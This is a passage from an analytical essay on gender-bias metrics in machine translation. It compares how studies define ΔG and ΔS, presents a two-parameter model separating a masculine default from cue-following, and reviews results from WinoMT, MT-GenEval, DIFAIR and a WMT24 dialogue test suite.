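Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, define ΔG with F1 but ΔS with accuracy. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, define both with accuracy. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, divide the F1 gap by the masculine score and report a percentage. The imaginary system above would get a different ΔG under each definition:

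| Study | ΔG from | ΔS from | ΔG of the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovsky and colleagues | F1 | F1 | 12.5 points |
| Saunders and Byrne | F1 | accuracy | 12.5 points |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | accuracy | accuracy | 40 points |
| Papi and colleagues | F1, relative | not used | 16.7% |

A paper's reported ΔG may not match the definition it states. The 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues also reports ΔR, the difference in recall between men and women. By the paper's definitions, ΔG and ΔR should be identical, since accuracy on men is masculine recall. But for one model, SMaLL-100, the average ΔG is 31.4 and the average ΔR is 57.5, most likely because ΔG was calculated from F1 scores. It is therefore safer to compare ΔG across papers after recomputing it from the accuracies for men and women, if the papers give them.

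### Why an inaccurate system can have a small ΔS

Costa-jussà and colleagues trained a translation model that shared all its components between four languages. In French, its accuracy was 45.6% and its ΔG was 25, even though its ΔS of 0.06 looks like almost no stereotyping. They found that their shared models strongly preferred masculine forms.

Saunders and Byrne explained that a model can ignore most of the pronouns and still show almost no difference in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical items. If it writes the masculine for nearly everyone, it gets about half of the pro-stereotypical items right (the men in masculine jobs) and about half of the anti-stereotypical ones (the men in feminine jobs).

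Simple algebra leads to the same conclusion. Suppose ΔS comes from accuracy, both sets contain equal numbers of men and women, and every output is either masculine or feminine. Then

ΔS = feminine share in feminine jobs − feminine share in masculine jobs

Using a feminine form for a feminine job raises ΔS, because it makes either a pro-stereotypical item right or an anti-stereotypical item wrong. Using one for a masculine job lowers ΔS, because the two item types are swapped. ΔS is therefore the stereotype difference from the previous section, calculated for people whose gender is known, and a strong default limits it in the same way.

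As a check, Saunders and Byrne also report the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs, which should be close to 1 on a balanced test. If the ratio is very high or very low, ΔS is not very informative.

In a 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues found that across seven model variants, better general translation went with higher accuracy on WinoMT and a smaller ΔG, but also with a larger ΔS (a correlation of 0.91). SMaLL-100 had an accuracy of 46% and a ΔS of 10, while NLLB-200, the better translator, had an accuracy of 62% and a ΔS of 25. Lee and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on stereotypes. That may be true, but a weaker masculine default also leaves more room for existing stereotypes to appear, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. The larger ΔS is also avoidable, since further training designed to make a version of NLLB-200 attend to gender raised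 its accuracy from 61.7% to 78.2% and cut its ΔS from 24.5 to 6.1.

### The argument for unambiguous sentences only

In *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, Renduchintala and Williams (2022) argue that researchers should measure bias only where the text settles the gender. If a sentence doesn't indicate whether a janitor is a man or a woman, either translation could be true, so a developer can excuse whichever one the system produces. But translating "nurse" with a feminine form in "My nurse is a good father" is a factual error, and they write that such mistakes "are not forgivable".

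They consider most earlier test sentences ambiguous, including WinoMT's, presumably because grammar alone doesn't determine whether "her" refers to the doctor or the nurse, so a reader has to work it out from the situation. In their own sentences, grammar leaves only one possibility. They wrote a small set of rules that combines jobs with words such as "sister", "father" and "himself", and generated up to 1.8 million English sentences for translation into 20 languages.

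They score each translation as correct, wrong or inconclusive. Translating "engineer" into Spanish as *ingeniería*, "engineering", is inconclusive, for example. The largest model they tested, a version of M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters, was correct on 63% of sentences in Spanish and 60% in Russian. But it gave people the wrong gender almost twice as often in Russian (38% of sentences) as in Spanish (20%). The remaining translations were inconclusive, 17% in Spanish and 2% in Russian.

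Researchers can still use sentences that make a person's gender clear to study stereotypes. Switching from jobs that match the gender stereotype to jobs that go against it lowered this model's accuracy more for women than for men in all 20 languages. In German, accuracy fell by 31 points for women and 13 points for men. Renduchintala and Williams also invented jobs such as "nurson" and "plumbervist", which should have no stereotype. The model still did better on men, which suggests that it has a masculine default as well as stereotypes.

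Their argument is convincing about what makes an individual translation wrong, but less convincing as a reason to ignore ambiguous sentences. A developer can excuse translating one janitor of unknown gender as a man, but a system that does so every time is much harder to excuse. Testing only clear sentences does not measure that pattern, and much ordinary text has no gendered pronoun.

It also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and penalises neutral wording. Renduchintala and Williams require an explicit masculine or feminine form whenever the English gives a gender. They acknowledge that this conflicts with how some people want to be described, including some French women who prefer the masculine form of their job title because they find it more prestigious.

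### MT-GenEval and its two scores

WinoMT's sentences all follow a few patterns. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences from Wikipedia to get more natural text. Annotators changed the gender cues in each one to make a second version, and professionals translated both versions into eight languages. The test has 600 such sentences per language, half about women and half about men. Another 1,100 sentences are ambiguous on their own but have a gender cue in the text just before them.

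The scoring relies on having two reference translations that differ only in gender. One Spanish pair describes a librarian whom a car runs over. The masculine version has *bibliotecario* and *atropellado*, and the feminine has *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. If the librarian is a man, the original score marks an output wrong if it contains any word found only in the feminine version, and otherwise marks it right. For the 600 paired sentences, Currey and colleagues count a pair as correct only if both versions are, so an always-masculine system scores 0% instead of 50%. (Manna and colleagues apply the same rule to WinoMT and call it Minimal Pair Accuracy.)

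The problem is that an output with no gendered word counts as right. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, found that an empty output scores 100% and that copying the English sentence scores at least 90.7% in every language. To address this problem, Lee and colleagues had already introduced a stricter score in 2023, Explicit Accuracy, which also requires at least one word found only in the right version.

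The strict score, by contrast, can mark a correct synonym wrong if it isn't in the reference. Both scores also count some gender errors where there are none. Merx and colleagues give the example of *le 17 mars*, "17 March", which counted as a masculine error because the reference had *du 17 mars* and *le* appeared only in the masculine version.

A third option is to leave out outputs that contain neither form. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, does this with MuST-SHE, a test based on TED talks. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 60 have the right form, 20 have the wrong form and 20 have neither:

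| Treatment of the 20 outputs with neither form | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as right (original MT-GenEval score) | 80% |
| Count them as wrong (strict score, and usual practice with WinoMT) | 60% |
| Leave them out (MuST-SHE) | 75% |

The right measure depends on the question. The strict score shows whether a system conveyed the person's gender. To show how often it misgendered someone, a researcher should report the 20 wrong forms.

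A translation can also have the right gender and still be worse for women. Currey and colleagues compared three commercial systems using BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with a reference translation. Masculine versions of sentences scored 9.6 points higher on average than feminine versions. Wrong gender endings account for some of this gap, but a German speaker who read the sentences with the largest gaps found other differences. One of the team's own models translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father" but "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother", and both translations would count as correct in a measure of gender accuracy.

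### Results from 2025 and 2026

Manna and colleagues report the most detailed recent WinoMT results, which are for Italian. They tested Llama 2, a general language model, and TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation. They also included earlier results for mBART.

| Accuracy on | Llama 2 | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,888 items | 48.9% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
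| Men in masculine jobs | 90.2% | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| Men in feminine jobs | 70.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| Women in feminine jobs | 39.5% | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| Women in masculine jobs | 9.9% | 40.9% | 35.9% |

Llama 2 used the right gender for fewer than one in ten women in masculine jobs. It did better on men in feminine jobs than on women in those jobs, so its masculine default was stronger than its stereotyping. TowerInstruct was right for 52.0% of women overall, compared with 23.3% for Llama 2, but did worse on men. Despite its higher accuracy on women, its ΔS, measured in accuracy, was 26 points, about the same as Llama 2's 25.

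Merx and colleagues tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, on the paired sentences of MT-GenEval. It scored 72.8% on the original measure and 59.2% on the strict one, so 13.6% of its outputs contained neither a wrong-gender word nor a right-gender word. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the strict score rose only to 65.2%. It seems unlikely that the model failed to follow such a direct instruction a third of the time. Much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from differences in wording and false alarms, and Merx and colleagues advise readers to trust comparisons between conditions more than the absolute figures.

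Papi and colleagues compare F1 scores for women and men across 21 systems on a spoken version of WinoMT. For Phi-4-Multimodal, a model that translates speech directly, the score for women was 65.8% lower than the score for men. Systems that first transcribed the speech and then translated it with Gemma 3 had gaps of about 26%. When Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, replaced Gemma 3, the gap was about 4% in favour of women. The transcription programs were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the translation model. A system that chose genders at random would also have a gap near zero, so a small gap isn't evidence of high accuracy.

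*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) included more capable models and converted their WinoMT results to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.81, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.70, GPT-4.1 0.64 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 0.16. A model's accuracy can't be calculated from these bias scores.

None of these overall accuracies is close to 100%, though some of the scores for men are. mBART used the right form for 92% of men in masculine jobs, and the stronger of two speech translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* did so for 91–94% of men, compared with 77–81% of women. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 3 from early 2025, so the best systems of late 2026 may well score much higher.

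A system with accuracy near 100% can't have large accuracy gaps between groups. If its average accuracy on two equally large groups is a, the gap is at most 2 × (1 − a). At 97%, for example, ΔG and ΔS can't exceed 6 points when calculated from accuracy. Error rates are more informative for such systems. A system that is right about 99% of men and 95% of women has a ΔG of only 4 points, but it misgenders women five times as often as men. With more than 1,800 sentences for each gender in WinoMT, that would be about 18 errors for men and 91 for women, a difference far too large to be chance.

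People need to check the remaining errors, because many may come from the scoring. When Currey and colleagues asked professional translators to judge correct reference translations, the translators accepted only 91% to 98% of them, depending on the language. A score of 97% could therefore mean that a system makes a few gender mistakes or none.

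## Why neither measure can replace the other

One test measures which gender a system defaults to when a person's gender is unknown, and the other measures how well it uses a pronoun that indicates the person's gender. Both involve the same system choosing between the same forms, and a system with a strong masculine default often misgenders more women. But a little algebra shows how much the two results can differ.

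### A model with two numbers

Let d be the chance that a system writes a masculine form when the text doesn't settle a person's gender. Let c be the chance that it follows a gender cue when there is one. When it doesn't follow the cue, it writes the masculine with chance d, as if the cue weren't there. For simplicity, suppose that every output is either masculine or feminine and that the test has as many men as women.

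The proportion metric then measures d directly. A man gets the right form if the system follows the cue, or if it ignores the cue and its default happens to be masculine. The same reasoning applies to women, so

accuracy on men = c + (1 − c)d

accuracy on women = c + (1 − c)(1 − d)

average accuracy = (1 + c) / 2

gap between men and women = (1 − c)(2d − 1)

The average doesn't depend on d, because a stronger masculine default adds as many correct answers for men as it removes for women. A system with c = 0.5 scores 75% whether it defaults to masculine half the time or always.

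In the gap, d is multiplied by 1 − c, because a default affects accuracy only where the system ignores the cue. If c = 1, the gap is zero whatever the default, even if the system writes the masculine for every person of unknown gender.

Here are two imaginary systems with opposite problems:

| | Strong default, follows cues | No default, mostly ignores cues |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.98 | 0.2 |
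| Masculine share when gender is unknown | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy on men | 99.9% | 60% |
| Accuracy on women | 98.1% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | 99% | 60% |
| Gap | 1.8 points | 0 points |

Testing only ambiguous inputs would make the right-hand system look perfectly fair, although it misgenders four people in ten when their gender is known. The left-hand system would look nearly perfect if only disambiguated inputs were tested, but it uses masculine forms for almost every doctor, driver and speaker whose gender is unspecified. Reporting only the accuracy gap would be even more misleading, because the right-hand system also does better on that measure.

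Real systems can be close to the left-hand column. TowerInstruct had a masculine share of 86% in the TED talk sentences that Rescigno and colleagues labelled. Where the English made the gender clear and the Italian marked it, the model was right in all 173 references to men and 104 of 112 references to women, or 97% overall.

In the same data, two models with similar defaults also differed in accuracy. mBART's masculine share was 88%, almost the same as TowerInstruct's, but mBART used the wrong form in 25 of 113 references to women (22%), compared with 7% for TowerInstruct.

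### Can accuracy reveal the default?

There is a reasonable objection to all this. The model has two unknowns, and a test that reports accuracy separately for men and women supplies two numbers, so a researcher could solve for both:

c = accuracy on men + accuracy on women − 1

d = errors on women / (errors on men + errors on women)

Psychologists have long used a similar approach in the weapon identification task, in which people see a face and then say whether an object is a gun or a tool. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* describes one model of the task, in which a person identifies the object correctly with probability C and otherwise answers "gun" with probability A. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* gives equations of the same form as those above for recovering C and A from people's errors. So if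 the model is right, accuracy by gender does contain information about the default.

In practice, this calculation is a poor substitute for testing ambiguous inputs, partly because it relies on errors. Better systems make fewer errors, so they need larger tests. On a test with 100 men and 100 women, the left-hand system above would make about two errors, far too few for an estimate. On WinoMT, with over 1,800 of each, it would make about 2 errors on men and 35 on women, enough to show that the default is strong. If c is exactly 1, the formula for d becomes zero divided by zero.

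The calculation also assumes that a system follows "he" and "she" equally often. Suppose a system is right about 90% of men and 60% of women. Two quite different systems would produce these figures:

| | Masculine default | Weak response to "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine share when gender is unknown | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of following "he" | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of following "she" | 50% | 20% |
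| Accuracy on men | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on women | 60% | 60% |

A few ambiguous inputs would distinguish them, which no amount of accuracy data can do. The right-hand column is also plausible. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch language model trained from scratch, reports that clear cues such as a female subject often did not shift the model's internal representation of a profession away from its stereotypical gender.

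### Prior Bias and Minimal Pair Accuracy

Manna and colleagues measured something close to d and c in the same models. For d, they used their version of WinoMT with "they" in place of "he" and "she". They call the masculine and feminine shares of the readable outputs the model's Prior Bias.

They used Minimal Pair Accuracy for c, a measure that *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a year earlier. It is the share of minimal pairs in which both translations have the right gender. One pair consists of "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The correct Italian translations use *la bibliotecaria* for the "she" sentence and *il bibliotecario* for the "he" sentence.

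If a system falls back on the same form in both versions, it gets exactly one of them right, so Minimal Pair Accuracy equals c in the two-number model. This wouldn't hold for a system that chose between the two forms at random with equal probability for each sentence, because it would get both versions right in 25% of pairs without using the pronoun.

Only tasks where gender belongs in the answer require the output to change with the person's gender. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of models that make decisions about people, counts an output that changes with a person's stated gender as bias. It otherwise agrees with Manna and colleagues that a default without any cue is a bias and that following evidence in the input is accuracy.

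Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on ordinary and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after further training (instruction tuning) on examples of translation requests and good responses.

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on men | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy on women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
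| Minimal Pair Accuracy | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Prior Bias (masculine share) | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

Llama 2 used the right form in about 52% of individual sentences, but it got both sentences right in only 13% of pairs. Most of its correct answers therefore used a form it also gave for the opposite pronoun. Among the older translation models in the 2025 paper, the share of pairs with both sentences right ranged from 6.1% for OPUS-MT to 38.5% for mBART.

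Further training Llama 2 on translated text to make TowerBase changed almost nothing in the outputs, while the instruction tuning that produced TowerInstruct nearly tripled Minimal Pair Accuracy. Manna and colleagues also measured attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on one word while producing another. In one of the components that respond most to "she", the weight on the pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came from the further training, which had not improved the translations. Attention to a pronoun can evidently increase without improving the translations, which is a good reason to measure c from outputs.

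### Does the model fit the data?

The Italian results allow a test. Average accuracy determines c, and Prior Bias measures d on a separate set of sentences, so together they predict the gap between men and women. Manna and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they report the figures needed for it.

Unreadable outputs count as errors in these accuracies. They make up 9.4% of outputs for Llama 2, 10.3% for TowerBase and 12.8% for TowerInstruct. If they were equally common for men and women, dividing each accuracy by the share of readable outputs corrects for them. For Llama 2, this gives 80.8 / 90.6 = 89.2% for men and 23.3 / 90.6 = 25.7% for women. Then c is 0.892 + 0.257 − 1 = 0.149, and the predicted gap is (1 − 0.149) × (2 × 0.853 − 1), or about 60 points.

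| | c | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.15 | 13.1% | 60.1 points | 63.5 points |
| TowerBase | 0.13 | 12.3% | 62.2 points | 62.2 points |
| TowerInstruct | 0.43 | 36.7% | 28.6 points | 24.0 points |

That is a good fit for such a crude model, although three related models are a small sample. The values of c are also close to Minimal Pair Accuracy, which should be a little lower than c because a pair with an unreadable translation can't count as correct.

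The pairs offer a partial check on the assumption about unreadable outputs. The accuracies on the two halves of the pairs, combined with Minimal Pair Accuracy, show how often a model got neither half right. This happened in about 8%, 11% and 11% of pairs, close to the shares of unreadable outputs. So in most of these pairs, the program probably failed on both versions of the sentence, and the models rarely reversed the genders.

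In the TED talk data, the model predicts gaps of 5 points for TowerInstruct and 18 for mBART, and the observed gaps are 7 and 21. However, TowerInstruct's c is 0.93 on that data and only 0.43 on WinoMT. In WinoMT a translator has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, whereas a TED speaker may say "women" and then "we". So c depends on the kind of text as well as the system, and the same is surely true of d.

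### Different defaults for different jobs

The model's most obvious simplification is that a system has one default for everybody. In practice, a system is not equally likely to use masculine forms for a mechanic and a nurse when their gender is unknown.

The formula for the gap between men and women still works with the average default if c is the same for every job. If the system is worst at following pronouns in the jobs where its masculine default is strongest, the real gap is larger than the predicted one.

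Llama 2 has this pattern. About 73% of the pairs it got right involved stereotypically feminine jobs. WinoMT has equal numbers of pairs for feminine and masculine jobs, so Llama 2 succeeded in about 19% of the pairs for feminine jobs and 7% of those for masculine jobs. It never translated "mechanic" as *la meccanica*. This imbalance may explain some of the 3 points by which Llama 2's gap exceeds the prediction, but not TowerInstruct's smaller gap, because TowerInstruct's correct pairs split almost evenly between feminine and masculine jobs.

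For stereotyping, a single default is useless, since it leaves out the thing under study. Giving each group of jobs its own default, with the same c for both, leads to a formula much like the one for the gap:

ΔS = (1 − c) × stereotype difference

Here, "stereotype difference" means the one measured for people of unknown gender. A system that follows pronouns well can have strong stereotypes and still have a small ΔS.

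This changes the picture of TowerInstruct. Its ΔS was 26 points and Llama 2's was 25, which looks like the same amount of stereotyping. But TowerInstruct follows pronouns almost three times as often, so it needs a much larger stereotype difference to end up with the same ΔS. Solving for the default separately in each group of jobs, after the same correction for unreadable outputs, gives these estimates:

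| Estimated masculine default | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine jobs | over 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Feminine jobs | 71% | 66% | 43% |
| Stereotype difference | 28 points | 33 points | 55 points |

Manna and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduced the masculine Prior Bias, which did fall from 85% to 75%. But if these estimates are roughly right, nearly all of the fall came from feminine jobs, and TowerInstruct's choice of gender for people of unknown gender depends on occupation about twice as strongly as Llama 2's. The estimates for masculine jobs are sensitive to the correction. Without it, they also fall somewhat, but less than those for feminine jobs. Splitting the "they" results by job would settle the question, but Manna and colleagues published only the overall shares.

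### Measuring uncertainty instead

Staliūnaitė and colleagues looked for a measure that would work on both kinds of input, starting from two conditions that an unbiased model should meet. The model should assign a higher probability to the correct form than to the wrong one when the text makes a person's gender clear, and it should be less certain when the text leaves the gender open.

Accuracy can't test the second condition, because an ambiguous input has no right answer to score against. The team therefore sampled 128 translations of each sentence and calculated their entropy, which measures how varied they are and is zero if they are all the same. The simplest version, gender entropy, uses only the gender of the translated noun, so it is highest when half of the samples are masculine and half feminine. Their preferred version compares whole translations by similarity of meaning. It can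 detect gender on other words, such as the feminine verb that some Russian translations used with a masculine noun for "courier".

They then compared the entropy for "he" and "she" sentences with the entropy for "they" sentences:

relative entropy = (entropy when settled − entropy when open) / average of the two

A negative value is desirable because it indicates more uncertainty when a person's gender is unknown than when it is known. The next table recalculates this value from the published entropies. The published figures for Tower+ appear to be plain differences, not divided by the average, which makes one of them more than four times too large.

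| | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT: accuracy | 68% | 64% | 45% | 49% |
| OPUS-MT: relative entropy | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| M2M100: accuracy | 71% | 62% | 48% | 48% |
| M2M100: relative entropy | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Tower+: accuracy | 87% | 76% | 58% | 51% |
| Tower+: relative entropy | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

OPUS-MT and M2M100 are much more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, but they are overconfident in Spanish and French. Their translations into these languages varied less when the person's gender was unknown than when a pronoun made it clear. Tower+, by contrast, had the highest accuracy in every language, and its translations varied more when the gender was unknown. So high accuracy doesn't guarantee suitable uncertainty, but a model can have both.

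Surprisingly, the two-number model predicts that a gendered pronoun can make a system less certain which gender to use. Take a system with d = 0.95 and c = 0.2. Its samples are masculine 95% of the time for "they" and 96% for "he". For "she", the pronoun shifts some samples to the feminine, but 76% are still masculine. The gender entropy, which would be 1 bit for an even split, is 0.29 bits for "they" and averages 0.52 bits for "he" and "she". The system is therefore less certain, on average, when the pronoun indicates the person's gender.

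A weakness of the preferred entropy measure is that translations can vary for reasons unrelated to gender. For example, "they" can be plural, and a translator can render it in several ways. The simpler gender entropy was lower for "they" in all 12 combinations of model and language for which the team reports it, including the Ukrainian and Russian ones that look good in the table above. In Russian, OPUS-MT's gender entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.03. The team doesn't report gender entropy for Tower+, so that model's good results might also be partly due to variation in wording.

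Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a version of OPUS-MT after debiasing, a procedure that tries to remove gender associations from the model's representations of job titles. When translating "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" into Ukrainian, the original model used a feminine noun for the mechanic in 72 of 128 samples, and the debiased model did so in all 128.

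Debiasing was a complete success on this sentence when measured by accuracy. But when "they" replaced "she", the original model always wrote a masculine noun and the debiased model always wrote a feminine one. Debiasing had apparently reversed the default, at least for this word. The Spanish result was more modest and arguably better. Feminine forms for "she" rose from 43 to 55 out of 128, while the translations of "they" stayed masculine.

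(The Ukrainian form that the team counts as feminine, *mekhanika*, is normally the word for mechanics as a subject. Some of the 128 may therefore be mistranslations and not women mechanics at all.)

Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that their measure registers this change as increased bias, but their published figures for the sentence show an improvement on that measure. Entropy for "they" fell from 2.38 to 2.03, but the average for "he" and "she" fell further, from 2.58 to 1.81, so relative entropy went from 0.08 to −0.11. An entropy of 2.38 for translations that all contained a masculine noun also suggests that much of this measure reflects something other than the noun's gender.

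Even a pure gender entropy would not show the direction of the bias. A model that writes the masculine 95% of the time has the same entropy as one that writes the feminine 95% of the time. Relative entropy doesn't isolate the default either. A system that follows every cue has a gender entropy of zero when the gender is known, so even with a masculine default of 95% it would get −2, the best possible score. Entropy can reveal overconfidence that a count of single translations would hide, but researchers still need the masculine share to know which gender the model is overconfident about.

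### One score for both

A single score that combines the two situations can mislead, even if it is convenient for ranking models. Some studies combine them unintentionally. Rescigno and colleagues report a masculine precision of 31.8% for TowerInstruct, which could suggest that most of its masculine forms were wrong. But the denominator is all 544 masculine tags in the Italian, including those for people whose gender the English doesn't specify. Only 8 of the model's masculine forms contradicted the English.

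Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, combined the two on purpose. Their test is in English and is for models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word. It has 2,506 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia and some from Reddit. In 984 of them the rest of the sentence settles the gender of the missing word, and in 1,522 it doesn't. For each sentence, they take the probability of the likeliest masculine word and that of the likeliest feminine word, and calculate the absolute difference. Then

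gender-specific score = average difference where the gender is settled

gender-neutral score = 1 − average difference where the gender is open

combined score = harmonic mean of the two

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A model that always chose the masculine with complete confidence would score 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, so its combined score would be 0. A model with no gender preference anywhere would also have a combined score of 0. Because the differences are absolute, stereotypes about mechanics can't cancel out opposite stereotypes about nurses, as they can in an overall masculine share. The best of the original models, XLNet-large, scored 70%, compared with 94% for a human annotator.

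The test is good at detecting debiasing that only removes information about gender from a model. A method called Auto-Debias raised BERT-base's gender-neutral score from 64% to 92%, which alone would suggest a large improvement. But the model's gender-specific score fell from 58% to 14%, and its combined score fell from 61% to 24%.

But the gender-specific score has an easily avoidable flaw. It uses absolute differences in probability, so favouring the wrong gender raises the score as much as favouring the right one by the same amount. Suppose a system has d = 0.9 and c = 0.2, and its probability for each form equals its chance of writing that form. When the text describes a woman, the system gives the masculine 72% and the feminine 28%, and the 44-point difference in favour of the wrong form counts as gender knowledge. Its gender-specific score on a balanced test would be 64%. If differences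 in favour of the wrong gender counted as negative, the score would be 20%, which equals c.

A high gender-neutral score can also be misleading. A model that rarely predicts gendered words gives both words a low probability, so the difference between them is small. Zakizadeh and colleagues found signs of this in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Its gender-neutral score was over 93%, but in sentences where the person's gender was known, its top prediction was a gendered word of either kind only 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT-base.

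Combining the scores hides the differences that a user would most want to know about. These two models have almost the same combined score:

| | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-large | 43% | 91% | 59% |
| BERT-base after a debiasing method called orthogonal projection | 60% | 60% | 60% |

ALBERT-large has almost no gender preference when the person's gender is unknown, but it is often uncertain when the gender is known. The debiased BERT-base does somewhat better when the gender is known but has much stronger preferences when it is unknown. Neither row shows which gender the model prefers.

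Any combined score also requires deciding how much weight to give each measure. By the same formula, the imaginary system with a 95% masculine default and nearly perfect use of cues would score 18%, and the one that mostly ignores cues would score 33%. But the first system would be a far better choice for someone translating biographies, which are full of pronouns. A weighted average that gave cue-following three-quarters of the weight would reverse the ranking, with 76% for the first system and 40% for the second. The right weights depend on how often a user's texts make a person's gender clear, and a benchmark designer can't know that for every user.

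## The 2024 dialogue test suite, which reports both measures

Dawkins and colleagues report both measures for the same systems, rather than a combined score, so that readers can compare them. Their WMT24 test suite consists of short English dialogues whose adjectives usually need a gender when translated into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic. Only some of the dialogues indicate the gender of the person described. The results show whether a system that follows stereotypes when the gender is unknown still follows them when a pronoun contradicts them.

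The suite was written for the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where developers submit their systems' translations of a shared set of texts. As WMT (2026) explains, researchers can contribute their own test suites. The organisers mix the suite's sentences with the ordinary test texts, developers translate everything, and the suite's creators get back the translations of their sentences. The 2024 suite has results for 16 systems in Spanish, 20 in Czech and 14 in Icelandic, or 50 combinations of system and language. The systems include general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, specialised translation models such as Unbabel-Tower70B, and commercial translation services, which the organisers anonymised as ONLINE-A, ONLINE-B and so on.

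### One sentence in three versions

Take the following sentence, in which the blank stands for a pronoun:

*The chaste secretary smiled. "I think I'm stubborn," ___ said to the handsome analyst.*

| Pronoun | Kind of input | Correct Spanish for "stubborn" |
|---|---|---|
| they | ambiguous | *terco* or *terca* |
| she | pro-stereotypical | *terca* |
| he | anti-stereotypical | *terco* |

The speaker is the secretary, a job the suite treats as stereotypically feminine, and "chaste" adds to the feminine impression. If "I'm" becomes "you're", the adjective describes the analyst. No pronoun indicates the analyst's gender, so the item is then ambiguous whichever word fills the blank.

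The suite has 22 feminine descriptions of this type, such as "pretty nurse", and 22 masculine ones, such as "strong doctor". Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" and "handsome" to WinoMT as hints that always agreed with the pronoun. In this suite, the adjective contradicts the pronoun in half of the sentences that establish the speaker's gender, which probably makes the anti-stereotypical items harder than WinoMT's.

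The dialogues draw on 350 adjectives, and there are four kinds of template:

| Template | English passages | Adjectives, gender unknown | Adjectives, gender known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking ("I said gently") | 910 | 910 | 0 |
| Stereotyped characters, one speaks | 1,056 | 704 | 352 |
| Stereotyped characters, both speak | 880 | 3,520 | 0 |
| Two speakers, no stereotypes | 3,840 | 3,120 | 9,360 |

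Dawkins and colleagues report the masculine and feminine shares for people of unknown gender, and accuracy for people of known gender. They calculate both measures on subsets balanced by type of adjective, among other things. Both measures exclude neutral forms, which made up about 39% of the Spanish translations according to their 2025 reanalysis. Accuracy is therefore the share of masculine and feminine forms that are correct, and translations that avoid gender don't lower a system's score.

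They report both measures because an effect found in ambiguous sentences may not persist when there is a clear gender cue. They expect that it usually will, and write that the underlying effect is typically "the same in both cases". Their results can be used to test this, at least for the characters and the speaker pairs.

### Suavely or gently

The shortest sentences in the suite follow the pattern of "I think I'm courageous," I said gently. The speaker is always "I", so the speaker's gender is unknown, and the only cue is the adverb. The team combined each of 130 adjectives with three stereotypically masculine adverbs (such as "suavely") and three stereotypically feminine ones, and also used each adjective without an adverb.

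| System and language | Masculine share, no adverb | Masculine adverb | Feminine adverb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH, Czech | 30% | 62% | 5% | 57 points |
| ONLINE-W, Czech | 41% | 61% | 12% | 50 points |
| ONLINE-W, Spanish | 74% | 92% | 50% | 42 points |
| Aya23, Spanish | 70% | 85% | 46% | 39 points |
| GPT-4, Icelandic | 52% | 64% | 29% | 35 points |
| GPT-4, Spanish | 99% | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
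| ONLINE-A, Czech | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2 points |

(In this and the following tables, the differences come from the unrounded figures.)

These effects are large for a word that carries so little information. CUNI-MH, a system from Charles University in Prague, almost always translates a person who speaks gently as a woman. Dawkins and colleagues report that most systems had a difference of more than 10 points. That is true of 28 of the 50 combinations of system and language, but the proportion varies a lot by language (14 of 20 systems in Czech, 8 of 14 in Icelandic and 6 of 16 in Spanish).

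GPT-4's results show how a default can hide a stereotype. In Spanish, it used the masculine for nearly everyone, so an adverb could make almost no difference. In Icelandic, where it had no strong default, the adverb changed the masculine share by 35 points. Testing only in Spanish would have suggested that adverbs hardly affect its translations.

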